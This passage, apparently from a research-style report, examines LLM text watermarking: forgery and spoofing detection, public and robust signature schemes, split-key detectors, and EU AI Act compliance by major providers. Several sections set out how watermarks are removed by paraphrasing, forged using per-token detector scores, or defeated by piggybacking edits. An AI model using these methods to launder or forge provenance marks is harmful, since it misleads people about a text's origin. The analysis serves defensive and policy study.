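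DualGuard detected spoofed text with an average AUROC of 0.93, while ordinary watermarks scored close to chance. But at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught only 26% to 78% of spoofed texts, depending on the model and the kind of text. It was also trained on examples of harmful content, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a spoof that only changes a fact, such as a number of Olympic medals.

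Feng and colleagues' fragile watermark responds to any visible change, whatever the subject. It also offers some protection against pattern learning. A forger could learn the durable watermark, with its one-token window, but could hardly learn the fragile one, which depends on all the preceding text. The detector would therefore report the forgery as tampered with. It would also report tampering if someone had corrected a spelling mistake in an answer, or quoted a paragraph accurately without the text before it. A provider could use the missing fragile watermark to disown a text, but the detector's result would not show whether the person who changed it meant harm.

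## Can forgery be ruled out by proof, and could the detector then be public?

A digital signature is a short string of digits that a signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that message, but cannot compute a valid signature for any other message.

If a provider signed each response and hid the signature in the text, outsiders could test the text themselves without being able to forge it. However, any change to the message invalidates the signature, even correcting one spelling mistake. This strictness is useful for bank transfers, but it is a problem for text, which people often edit.

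*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* gives two reasons for wanting a public detector. Someone who wonders whether a model wrote the summary of their medical records may not want to send it to the provider. A court also can't reasonably ask a provider to test a text that the provider is accused of generating. Publishing the key of an ordinary watermark would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to any text.

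### A signature spread over the text

The scheme in that paper hides a signature as follows:

1. The model writes an opening block of tokens in the normal way.
2. The provider signs this block, adds error correction to the signature, and scrambles the result with a mask computed from the same block, so that the digits look like coin flips.
3. For each digit, the model drafts another block of tokens. A public hash function, which turns any text into random-looking digits, assigns the draft a 0 or a 1. If it is the wrong digit, the model drafts the block again. This takes two drafts on average.

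The detector tries every position as the start of an opening block, reads one digit from each block that follows, removes the mask and checks the signature. It uses no secret information, so anyone can run it.

The error correction is for passages where the model has no choice of words. The sampler accepts a few wrong digits there, and the detector corrects them. Error correction does little against edits, because each block's digit also depends on all the earlier blocks that carry the same signature. Changing one word leaves every later digit in that signature with only an even chance of being right. The proof therefore guarantees detection only if the text keeps an unedited stretch at least twice the combined length of an opening block and its signature. A stretch of that length contains a complete block and signature wherever it begins.

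*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* notes that the proofs assume at least λ bits of entropy in each block. With λ = 128 and one bit of entropy per token, a block is 128 tokens long. A compact signature has 384 digits, each taking one block, so the opening block and the signature need an unbroken stretch of 49,280 tokens, about the length of a novel. Blocks of 16 tokens would shorten this to 6,160 tokens, before any error correction, but would weaken the guarantee that the text looks unwatermarked. In the paper's tests, the software stopped the model from ending its answer until the signature was complete.

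The proof against forgery also shows only that any flagged text must share at least one block-length stretch with something the model wrote. The signature covers only the opening block, and the hash and the mask are public. A forger could therefore keep a genuine opening block and its signature and write something else after it, redrafting each block until the digits came out right. The detector would flag thousands of tokens, of which the model wrote only the first 16 or 128. The paper's remark that a flagged text must consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens goes further than its theorem.

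### Signing a summary of the content

A signature can survive small edits if the provider signs a summary of the content that those edits don't change. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) tried this for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. A neural network reduces the picture to an embedding, which resizing or compression barely alters. The provider signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture. The detector extracts them, verifies the signature, and checks that the picture's current embedding nearly matches the signed one.

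They prove that this works if all the parts do. The weak part is the embedding. A public detector has to include the network that computes it, so an attacker can adjust an unrelated picture until its embedding matches the signed one. Fairoze and colleagues measured how well such networks tell altered copies of a picture from different pictures. One of the best had an AUROC of 0.986. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, this fell to 0.057, which means the network nearly always rated two different pictures as more similar than a picture and its altered copy. Apple ran into the same problem in 2021. It put a network of this kind on its customers' devices to recognise images of child abuse, and researchers soon found ways to make unrelated pictures match.

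Fairoze and colleagues expect any public detector that relies on a neural network to face the same kind of attack, but they don't prove that robustness and public detection are incompatible. More accurate networks resisted the attack slightly better, and some other design might succeed. The encoders behind sentence-level text watermarks look like a weak starting point, because they often fail to detect an inserted "not".

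### Robust signatures

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues replaced the neural network with a property-preserving hash, a function with a proven guarantee. It gives each text a shorter fingerprint, and anyone can compare two fingerprints to tell whether the texts differ in more than a set share of their digits. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both texts to fool it.

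A robust signature consists of a text's fingerprint, computed with a hash function, and an ordinary signature on that fingerprint. To check an edited text, the verifier confirms that the signature is valid and, using the fingerprint, that the text is close enough to the original. A forger must either sign a new fingerprint, which would break the ordinary signature, or reuse a signed fingerprint for a text that is far from the original, which would break the hash. Cryptographers know how to build both the signature and the hash from standard assumptions.

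To watermark a response, the provider divides it into long blocks and hides a robust signature of each block in the next one. The detector slides a two-block window along the text, reads a signature from the second block and checks it against the first.

Lin and colleagues use this to satisfy a definition of unforgeability that assumes a strong attacker, who can request any number of watermarked responses and, in the public version, also holds the detection key. The scheme is unforgeable if every flagged text that such an attacker can produce with realistic computing power contains a stretch of a set length that is close to a response the attacker received. Robustness is the converse requirement that the detector flag every text containing a long enough stretch close to a genuine response.

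The detector is guaranteed to find the watermark only if both blocks are close to the original, but a positive result proves this only for the first block. The second just carries the signature. In the public version, the key that reads hidden digits can also be used to hide them, so a forger could write the second block from scratch. Lin and colleagues limit this problem by checking longer chains. If ten blocks in a row verify, the first nine must be close to nine consecutive blocks of a single response, which also stops a forger from splicing together pieces of different answers.

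### Piggybacking becomes traceable

If the answer about Usain Bolt were long enough, changing "eight" gold medals to "three" would not make it a forgery under Lin and colleagues' scheme, and it would still count as watermarked. They acknowledge that a text can be close to a genuine output without deserving to be attributed to the model, and they doubt that any single measure of closeness could settle every such case.

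Their answer is a second property, recoverability. The detector flags the text and also returns the original wording of the passage that someone copied and edited. It can do this because the fingerprint and the edited text together contain enough information to work out which digits changed. Anyone with the key would see that the model wrote "eight". A companion guarantee ensures that whatever the detector recovers is part of a response that the attacker received. So the scheme does not rule out piggybacking, but it lets a provider show what its model wrote, as long as the change is not in the last block. A public key would also let strangers recover words that an honest user had replaced, such as a name.

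The scheme measures closeness by Hamming distance, so it covers only substitutions. If someone inserts a word, the rest of that block no longer matches its fingerprint, so the detector would probably miss the watermark there, whether or not the edit was honest. Lin and colleagues believe a version that handles insertions and deletions is feasible.

Unforgeability holds for any text, however little entropy it has, but detection requires a lot of entropy. A fingerprint that tolerates changes to 5% of a block's digits must be at least 29% as long as the block, and all of it must fit in the next block. The secret-key version hides the fingerprint there with a pseudorandom code that tolerates errors in fewer than a quarter of its digits, including the errors that arise wherever the text's next digit was already determined. Staying below a quarter takes at least half a bit of entropy per binary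 digit, or 8.5 bits per token at 17 digits per token, whereas realistic text has about one bit per word.

The public version borrows the method of redrafting blocks, so it needs at least as much text as the 2023 scheme. It also tolerates far fewer edits than the secret-key version, and none in the opening part of each block. The paper includes no experiments. It shows that robustness and unforgeability are compatible in principle, which had been in doubt, but no provider could use the scheme on a chatbot's answers.

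### What a public detector gives an attacker

Since no provable scheme is practical yet, Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland asked in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) how much harm it would do to publish the detector of an ordinary watermark. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B write 1,000 answers to everyday questions, averaging about 360 tokens. They set the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and tested four watermarks: Gumbel-max and a green list, each with one key and with two. For forgery, they started from answers written by people. The table gives the range of success rates across the four watermarks.

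| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent removal, because a small open model can already remove most watermarks by rephrasing the text. From a yes-or-no detector, an attacker mainly learns when to stop rephrasing, so the text changes a little less.

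Forgery becomes much easier when the detector returns a score for each token. For the Gumbel-max watermark with one key, forgeries that changed a tenth of the words succeeded 0.2% of the time with no detector, 0.3% with a yes-or-no answer and 56% with token scores. A forger can use the scores to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. A detector that returns only a p-value for the whole text reveals nearly as much, because a forger can submit the text with and without a word and compare the results, though this takes many more queries.

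The low figures for yes-or-no answers depend on how many times the forger can query the detector. Each unrelated rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false positive, so a forger who could submit 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one flagged. A provider would need to limit queries or set a stricter threshold.

A yes-or-no detector also has to run on the provider's computers, because anyone who can download the detector and its key can calculate the score of every token. The patient with the medical summary would therefore still have to send it to the provider, and the court would still have to trust the provider's answer.

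### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise based on TextSeal, which randomly chooses between two keys before each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. The public detector uses only half of the signal, so it flagged fewer unedited answers (91%) than the provider's detector, which combines both keys (98.3%).

At each position in an untouched text, the public score is as likely to exceed the private score as to fall below it, and the differences roughly cancel out. Someone who edits the text without a detector lowers both scores equally. A forger guided by the public detector raises only the public score, and someone who uses the detector to remove the watermark lowers mainly that score.

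The provider tests for this imbalance by adding up the differences between the two scores. It then randomly flips the signs of the differences 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is as extreme as the real one. If the combined detector flags a text, the provider checks whether the public half is suspiciously strong. Otherwise it checks whether that half is suspiciously weak. Unwatermarked text can fail at either stage, so the overall rate of false flags is about 2 in 1,000.

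The table shows how often forgeries succeeded when the forger had token scores from the public half:

| Words changed | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the combined detector | Also passed the imbalance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 56% | 23% | 18% |
| 20% | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0% |

A calculation explains why the forger's success rises and then falls. Suppose the forger pushes the public score to z standard deviations above chance while the private score stays at chance. The combined score and the imbalance both average z/√2, because each contains the signal of one key and the noise of two. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, both thresholds are about 3.1, which corresponds to a z of 4.4. If z is lower, the combined detector will probably miss the text, and if it is higher, the imbalance will probably reveal the forgery. Even a forger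 who aims for exactly 4.4 needs the private score to land above its average, which happens by luck half the time.

Milis and colleagues tested such a forger, who knew about the second test and stopped a chosen distance past the public threshold. The best of three settings aimed for a z of about 4.3, and 44.7% of its forgeries passed both tests. That is close to the predicted maximum of one half, so finer tuning would gain the forger little. The forger can't tell which forgeries passed, because only the provider can calculate the private score. The provider could lower the maximum to about 29% by running the imbalance test at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it would wrongly flag 1 in 100 genuine watermarked texts as forged.

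The imbalance test catches many attackers who try to remove the watermark by following the public scores too closely. When a fifth of the words were changed this way, 99% of the texts escaped the combined detector, but only 3% also passed the imbalance test. Changing the same share of words at random, without using the detector, got 27% of texts past both. Plain rephrasing got 82% past both, or 99% when a different open model, Gemma-3-4B, did the rephrasing.

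The results varied by language. With a fifth of the words changed, 7% of English forgeries and 36% of Pashto forgeries passed both tests, although each language had fewer than 100 texts.

### Secrecy instead of proof

Milis and colleagues don't claim that their watermark is unforgeable. The split key protects the provider only as long as outsiders know nothing about the private half, and no theorem shows that they can't learn it. A forger who studies a large collection of watermarked responses, without using any detector, learns both halves at once and so keeps them in balance. In the study, this worked for most texts when the keys used windows of two tokens, but at most 3% of the time with windows of three. These results come from one attack, and a better one could succeed more often. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, by contrast, forging a text would require breaking a hash function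 or a signature scheme of a kind that cryptographers have tried to break for decades.

Piggybacking also gets past the imbalance test. Changing "eight" to "three" in the answer about Usain Bolt disturbs both halves equally, so the provider's detector would report the watermark as genuine. Unlike the detector in a recoverable scheme, it could not show what the model originally wrote.

The public half is useful for text that nobody has tried to disguise or forge. For example, someone who receives an email from another person's AI assistant could check it without asking the provider. In a dispute, a positive result from the public detector proves little, because a forger with token scores can get one almost every time by changing a fifth of the words. Detecting the forgery requires the private key, and the provider accused of writing the text holds that key.

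## What do the guarantees amount to in the systems deployed under the EU AI Act?

EU law now requires the companies that hold these keys to mark their models' text and give other people a way to check for the mark. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, with some exceptions, to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost of marking and the current state of the art.

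The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. This grace period covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

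National authorities enforce the marking obligation, and at least one country, Sweden, has left a gap in supervision. The Swedish telecoms regulator's mandate to check marking ends on 31 December 2026, and Dagens PS notes that the replacement agency's instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate. The practical details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the Code, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, although this is not conclusive proof. Companies that use other measures have to show that those are adequate, and the Commission notes that different national authorities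 will assess them case by case.

The Code requires signatories to watermark free-form text (text that is not inside a file) longer than 200 tokens, though it states that the mark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Text inside a PDF or Word file also needs digitally signed metadata. The Code's quality requirements apply to all of a provider's marking techniques taken together, so good metadata can make up for a weak watermark in a file, but a chatbot answer copied into an email has only the watermark. Providers may also keep a searchable log of their outputs, as Krishna and colleagues recommended, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code.

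Signatories must test how well their marks survive ordinary processing, which the Code says includes word substitution, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles". They must also assess deliberate attacks, including whether the detector can tell that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent where a text came from. No watermark that Google, Anthropic or OpenAI is known to use does well on the harder tests. One paraphrase usually removes the mark, and inserting "not" into a watermarked answer barely changes its detection score.

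The Code requires robustness only "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider can fail these tests and still comply. If a regulator objected that sentence-level watermarks survive paraphrasing far more often, the provider would probably win the argument today, because those schemes need far more computing and Article 50(2) lets providers take cost into account.

Signatories test their systems against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Desmarais reports that it is uncertain whether textGrain will satisfy the law, because there is no clear legal standard for how well a watermark has to work. A proven bound on false positives would help a provider document its error rate, but the Code does not require a proof or set a maximum rate.

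The detector must be free for nearly everyone and, in most cases, open to the public. Free-form text is an exception to public access because its watermarks are less reliable. Until better detectors become standard, providers may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational institutions. A university can therefore ask for access, but a student it accuses is not on the list. Whoever runs the check can at least download a signed record of the result.

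By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors interoperable. They can adopt a standard way of routing queries to each other's detectors, build a shared detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or use another method that works equally well.

Running every text through every detector makes false positives more likely. If ten detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, an unwatermarked text has almost a 10% chance of setting off at least one. A signpost avoids this by directing the text to a single detector, but it would have to survive editing for the text to reach the right one.

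### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

The three companies have made different choices about where to apply their watermarks and who may check for them:

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Coverage | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; selected models for developers worldwide |
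| Default | On | On, with no opt-out | On for eligible EU users; off for developers |
| Exceptions | Some generated text carries no mark | Six older models may not mark reliably with non-default sampling settings | ChatGPT and Codex outside the EU |
| Who can run the detector | No public tool for Gemini's text | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
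| What a positive result means | The text scored above a threshold; the released detector can also return "uncertain" | Claude was probably involved at some point | The text carries an OpenAI watermark |

Information Age reports that Google marks most, but not all, of its generated text. The other details for Google come from Nemecek and colleagues. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the six older Claude models, as well as newer models that have no such exception. Developers often change these settings, which include temperature, for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

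Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI watermarks text by default only in the EU, which it said would let it learn from real use, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). The same ChatGPT answer may therefore be watermarked in Vienna but not in Zurich. OpenAI did not say in its October announcement whether EU users can switch the watermark off. The company plans to release textGrain as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Outsiders could then test the method much as they can test SynthID-Text.

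Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents a positive result as proof of authorship. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. OpenAI cautions that its watermark does not measure how much a person contributed, and that a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text.

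Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could leave an AI signature in them. This could well happen with translations but is less likely with light corrections. Suppose a 400-token press release would score seven standard deviations above chance if Claude had written all of it. If Claude freely chose only a tenth of the words, the average score would be 0.7, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag the release about 5% of the time.

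### OpenAI's decision in 2024

OpenAI had a working text watermark two years before it deployed one, and in August 2024 it explained why it had not released it. The Decoder reports that the detector worked well against small changes, but that OpenAI called it "trivial" to evade by translating the text, rewriting it with another model, or inserting and then removing special characters. OpenAI also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and about the total number of false flags across large volumes of text. An OpenAI spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks, Digital Trends reports. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal.

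OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers applies even when the detector is right, unlike the known bias of style classifiers. If a student wrote an essay and ChatGPT polished it, a detector could find the watermark, but the student would suffer only if the university treated polishing as cheating. People who write in a second language would face this more often because they ask for more help.

All of these problems remained in October 2026. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate to 17%. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* reports that detection is also much weaker for recipes. OpenAI gives such limitations as part of its reason for restricting the detector, whereas anyone can use its checks for images and audio, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent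 AI ecosystem* (2026). The EU AI Act required OpenAI to mark text. Restricting the detector reduces the harm from false accusations but does not improve the watermark.

Anthropic's launch seems to have met the resistance predicted in the survey. Nemecek and colleagues describe press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. They also describe a supposed watermark remover that collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

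### Testing the public version of SynthID-Text

Many of those users feared that watermarking would make Claude's answers worse, especially its code. Nobody outside Anthropic could check, because users can't turn the watermark off. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues instead tested Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

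Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it but with the same random seed, and once without it and with a different seed, to show how much two ordinary answers differ. On average, the watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed changed it by up to 1.5%. An AI judge that was not told which answers were watermarked rated most pairs as ties, and the watermarked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. Every result for prose fell within limits that Nemecek and colleagues had set in advance.

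The theorem about distortion-free output predicts this result for single responses. The test used English prompts and a model in place of human readers, and it did not measure whether repeated answers to the same question became more alike.

For code, each model made ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, more than chance would easily explain. A three-point loss is surprising for a distortion-free scheme, but the guarantee holds only on average over keys. If the test used a single set of keys, that set may have made Llama's wrong answers more likely. Repeating the test with many sets would show whether this was the cause.

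At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 39% of 200-token passages of watermarked prose from each model. At 400 tokens, it flagged 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama. On code, it was barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty begins. The watermark should therefore worry regulators who hope to detect machine-written code more than it worries programmers.

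The rates for prose also rise more slowly with length than the simplest theory predicts. If the scores of watermarked passages vary by about one standard deviation, a 39% detection rate corresponds to an average score of about 2.05. Doubling the length should raise the average to 2.9 and the detection rate to about 71%. The actual rate is probably lower because answers differ in how much choice they leave the model. A passage whose wording is nearly forced still scores close to chance at 400 tokens, while an open-ended one may already be detectable at 200.

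### The method and the products

These detection rates are far below the roughly 80% that OpenAI reports for textGrain at 200 tokens, and below those in Meta's tests of SynthID-Text. Google's and Anthropic's detectors may still catch most watermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues averaged the tournament's coin values without weighting tokens by their estimated entropy, a step that improved detection in Meta's tests. Google's software also includes a trained detector, which they did not use. The models, questions and sampling settings differed too.

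Neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark in its products or how it calibrates its detector. Providers may also turn the watermark off wherever the model has little choice of words. Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where the text requires an exact word. This could mean that Anthropic turns it off there, or only that the key has no effect when one word has nearly all the probability. A provider that turns the watermark off in such places might leave much of the code its model writes unmarked, and outsiders would not know how much.

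Nemecek and colleagues examined claims that users and providers had made about watermarks and asked what evidence would settle each. Outsiders can test only one of these claims on the product itself, Anthropic's assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and tests have supported it so far. Testing whether the watermark affects quality requires pairs of answers from the deployed model, with the watermark on and off. To test robustness, or to find out how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has edited, researchers need access to the deployed detector. Providers could supply both the paired answers and the detector access with little effort. Google has already compared live Gemini responses with the watermark on and off, but it published only overall results, which nobody else can check.

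Privacy is harder to verify. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no information about users, and the published SynthID-Text method embeds none. But a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can show whether a provider does this, and that only an audit of its keys could.

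That conclusion may be a little too strong, because two customers could test whether they share a key. SynthID-Text is not undetectable, and a fixed key favours the same words whenever the same context recurs. The customers could each send the model the same short prompt many times and compare how often each word appears. If both sets of outputs favoured the same words more than the unwatermarked model would, that would suggest a shared key. The test would not cover other customers, so ruling out targeted tracing would still require an audit.

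The security vendor Lasso claims that watermarking can change whether a model refuses a request, which is also plausible in some cases. Suppose a model would refuse a borderline request half the time, depending on the first word of its reply. A particular watermark key may make it refuse nearly every time or hardly ever, even though the average refusal rate across keys is still one half. The key has little effect if the model would almost always refuse the request anyway. Nemecek and colleagues dropped every question that led to a refusal, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim. A provider could settle the question by comparing refusal rates with the watermark on and off, using the keys it deploys.

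### What would make the claims checkable

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. Providers would release matched answers and a detector that returns a score, and would disclose their watermark settings. Accredited auditors would inspect the keys and the detector's error rates. Everyone would use the same test protocol and report results separately for each language and type of content. The providers' detectors would share an interface.

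The first remedy conflicts with what Milis and colleagues found, because a score that helps researchers measure robustness also helps forgers. Giving scores only to vetted researchers and limiting their queries would keep most of the benefit. Disclosing the settings carries a smaller risk. Nemecek and colleagues argue that disclosure would not make removal easier, and they are probably right, since ordinary paraphrasing already removes watermarks without knowledge of the settings. Disclosure could save a forger some work, because the pattern-learning attack begins with knowing how the scheme is built.

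They also write that the Code specifies none of the missing pieces, but this overlooks its rules on interoperability. The February 2027 deadline covers much of their fifth remedy. But the Code does not require providers to publish matched answers or their settings, and it lets them decide whether to involve independent experts in testing. National authorities can demand documents and access to the marking and detection systems, so they could learn far more than the public if they have the staff to examine what they receive.

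### How many flags would be wrong?

Anthropic says that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". The false-positive theorem gives a different probability, the chance that a text without a watermark is flagged. Someone reading a result wants to know the chance that a flagged text has a watermark, which also depends on how common watermarked texts are.

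Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 carry the watermark. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900. If it detects 95% of the watermarked essays, as OpenAI reports for favourable 400-token passages, it flags 104 essays in all, and 9 of those flags are wrong. If the students' editing has cut the detection rate to 17%, it flags only 26, and 9 are still wrong. A stricter threshold would help, at the cost of missing more essays. The last two rows of the table estimate this, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one:

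| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 1% false-positive rate | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Edited, 1% | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| Unedited, 0.1% | 81 | 0.9 | 1% |
| Edited, 0.1% | 4.3 | 0.9 | 17% |

The share of flags that are wrong rises quickly as watermarked essays become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays had the mark, about half of the flags would be wrong, even if nobody had edited the essays. With 100 marked essays, checking all 1,000 with ten companies' detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag about 86 of the 900 unmarked essays, nearly as many as would be flagged correctly.

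A negative result is also weak evidence once people edit the text. In the second row, the detector leaves 974 essays unflagged, and 83 of them, or 8.5%, carry the watermark. Before the check, the chance that an essay carried it was 10%, so a negative result hardly lowers that chance. A correct flag establishes only that the watermark is there. Some of the 95 students may have written an essay in their own language and had the chatbot translate it.

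A day after the transition period ended, Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported that students who hand in a chatbot's work now run a much greater risk. This is true of a student who submits a long, unedited answer from a watermarked model to a university with access to the right detector. Infostart also says that even slight rewriting makes the pattern practically disappear, but this overstates the effect. OpenAI's detector still found the watermark in two-thirds of passages after a tenth of the words had been changed.

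OpenAI's *Content provenance* advises customers to treat a positive result from its image and audio checks as evidence within a broader review, and to involve a person when the stakes are high. A university that applied the same advice to essays would look at drafts and talk to the student before deciding anything.

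## Did the formal definitions serve the purpose of knowing where text came from?

A university that talks to a student about an essay wants to know who wrote it, but a watermark detector shows only whether the essay's words agree with one provider's key. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Anthropic acknowledges that the key can show only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text.

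### Matching the aims to the properties

How much this limitation matters depends on why someone is checking the text.

| Aim | Property that would serve it | Is it provable? | What no definition covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching undisclosed AI writing | Low false-positive rate, reliable detection, robustness | Yes, except that robustness covers only limited edits | Unmarked models; human drafts that a model edited |
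| Filtering training data | Low false-positive rate, reliable detection | Yes, for text with enough entropy | Unmarked models; bulk access to detectors |
| Tracing mass-produced spam | Reliable detection across many texts | Yes, for limited edits | Operators who run an unmarked model |
| Blaming a provider | Unforgeability | Yes, but not yet in a practical scheme | Small edits that reverse the meaning |
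| Clearing a provider | Detection after any edit | No | Output that the provider never marked |
| Proving human authorship | None | No | How the text came to be written |

For student essays, the disagreement is mostly about how much effort cheaters will make. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that even a weak unmarked model can remove the watermark by paraphrasing, and that cheaters could use a public detector to keep rewording until the text passed. Aaronson agrees that removal takes only "a little extra work", but he said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that "most academic cheaters are pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work".

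The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers some evidence for Aaronson's view. He argues that anyone can already run an essay through Pangram and revise it until it passes, yet almost nobody seems to, and people keep getting caught. But we wouldn't hear about the people who do this successfully, which weakens the evidence. Mowshowitz also concedes that a cheat who removes the watermark could then cite the negative result as a defence.

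Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, also objected that a determined cheat can choose a model that has no watermark. Google was already marking Gemini's text by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to mark theirs, at least in some places. But Hindustan Times reports that the makers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek have not. Cheating without a watermark now often means giving up the most popular chatbots, which will stop only some students.

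A correct positive can also mislead. Mowshowitz points out that the watermark measures how much a model processed the words, so two students who get the same proofreading help from Claude can get different results. If Claude makes the corrections itself, the essay may carry the mark, but it won't if the student makes them by hand from Claude's list of errors.

Filtering training data suits the definitions better, because the developer cares about the whole collection rather than any single page. Suppose 10% of pages carry a watermark, and a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. Discarding every flagged page lowers the watermarked share to about 2%, but also removes one in a hundred of the unmarked pages. The main obstacle is access to the detectors, because the developer would have to run every provider's detector on billions of pages, and the EU's Code of Practice lets providers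 restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

Spam gives the detector more text. By the figures for textGrain, an unedited 40-token post would score about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag only 18% of such posts. Pooling 100 posts from one account raises the expected score to 14. Even if the operator's rewriting left only a fifth of the signal, the pooled score would average 2.8, and the detector would flag about 70% of such accounts. Pooling works only if the posts came from a marked model. Aaronson told Axios that he considers propaganda a more serious problem than cheating, and gave the example of Russian intelligence filling discussions with pro-Kremlin talking points. Watermarks are weakest against this kind of misuse, because an intelligence service can easily run an open model without one.

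Blaming a provider for a text requires unforgeability. Clearing a provider is harder, because it requires a detector that would flag any text the model wrote, however it was edited afterwards. OpenAI's help page for its image and audio checks lists reasons a genuine output might show no signal: it may predate the marking, it may come from a product that doesn't support it, or editing may have degraded the watermark. These reasons apply to text too.

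A watermark cannot prove that a person wrote a text. Someone can type out a model's answer word for word, so two identical texts can have different origins. If the model doesn't watermark its output, no one can tell them apart from the text alone.

### What the formal framing achieved

The clearest gain is that an operator can choose a false-positive rate and calculate the threshold that gives it. John Thickstun told Hindustan Times that, with certain combinations of words, a passage as short as a tweet could be enough for a rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate takes about 13 bits of evidence, or two-thirds of a bit per word over 20 words. This is most of the entropy in ordinary prose, so few tweets would qualify. Researchers then at Northern University in Bangladesh, cited in the same article, examined three watermarking implementations and argued that none was statistically certain enough for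 an American courtroom. With enough text, a stricter threshold can meet an objection about false positives, but it can't show who was using the model.

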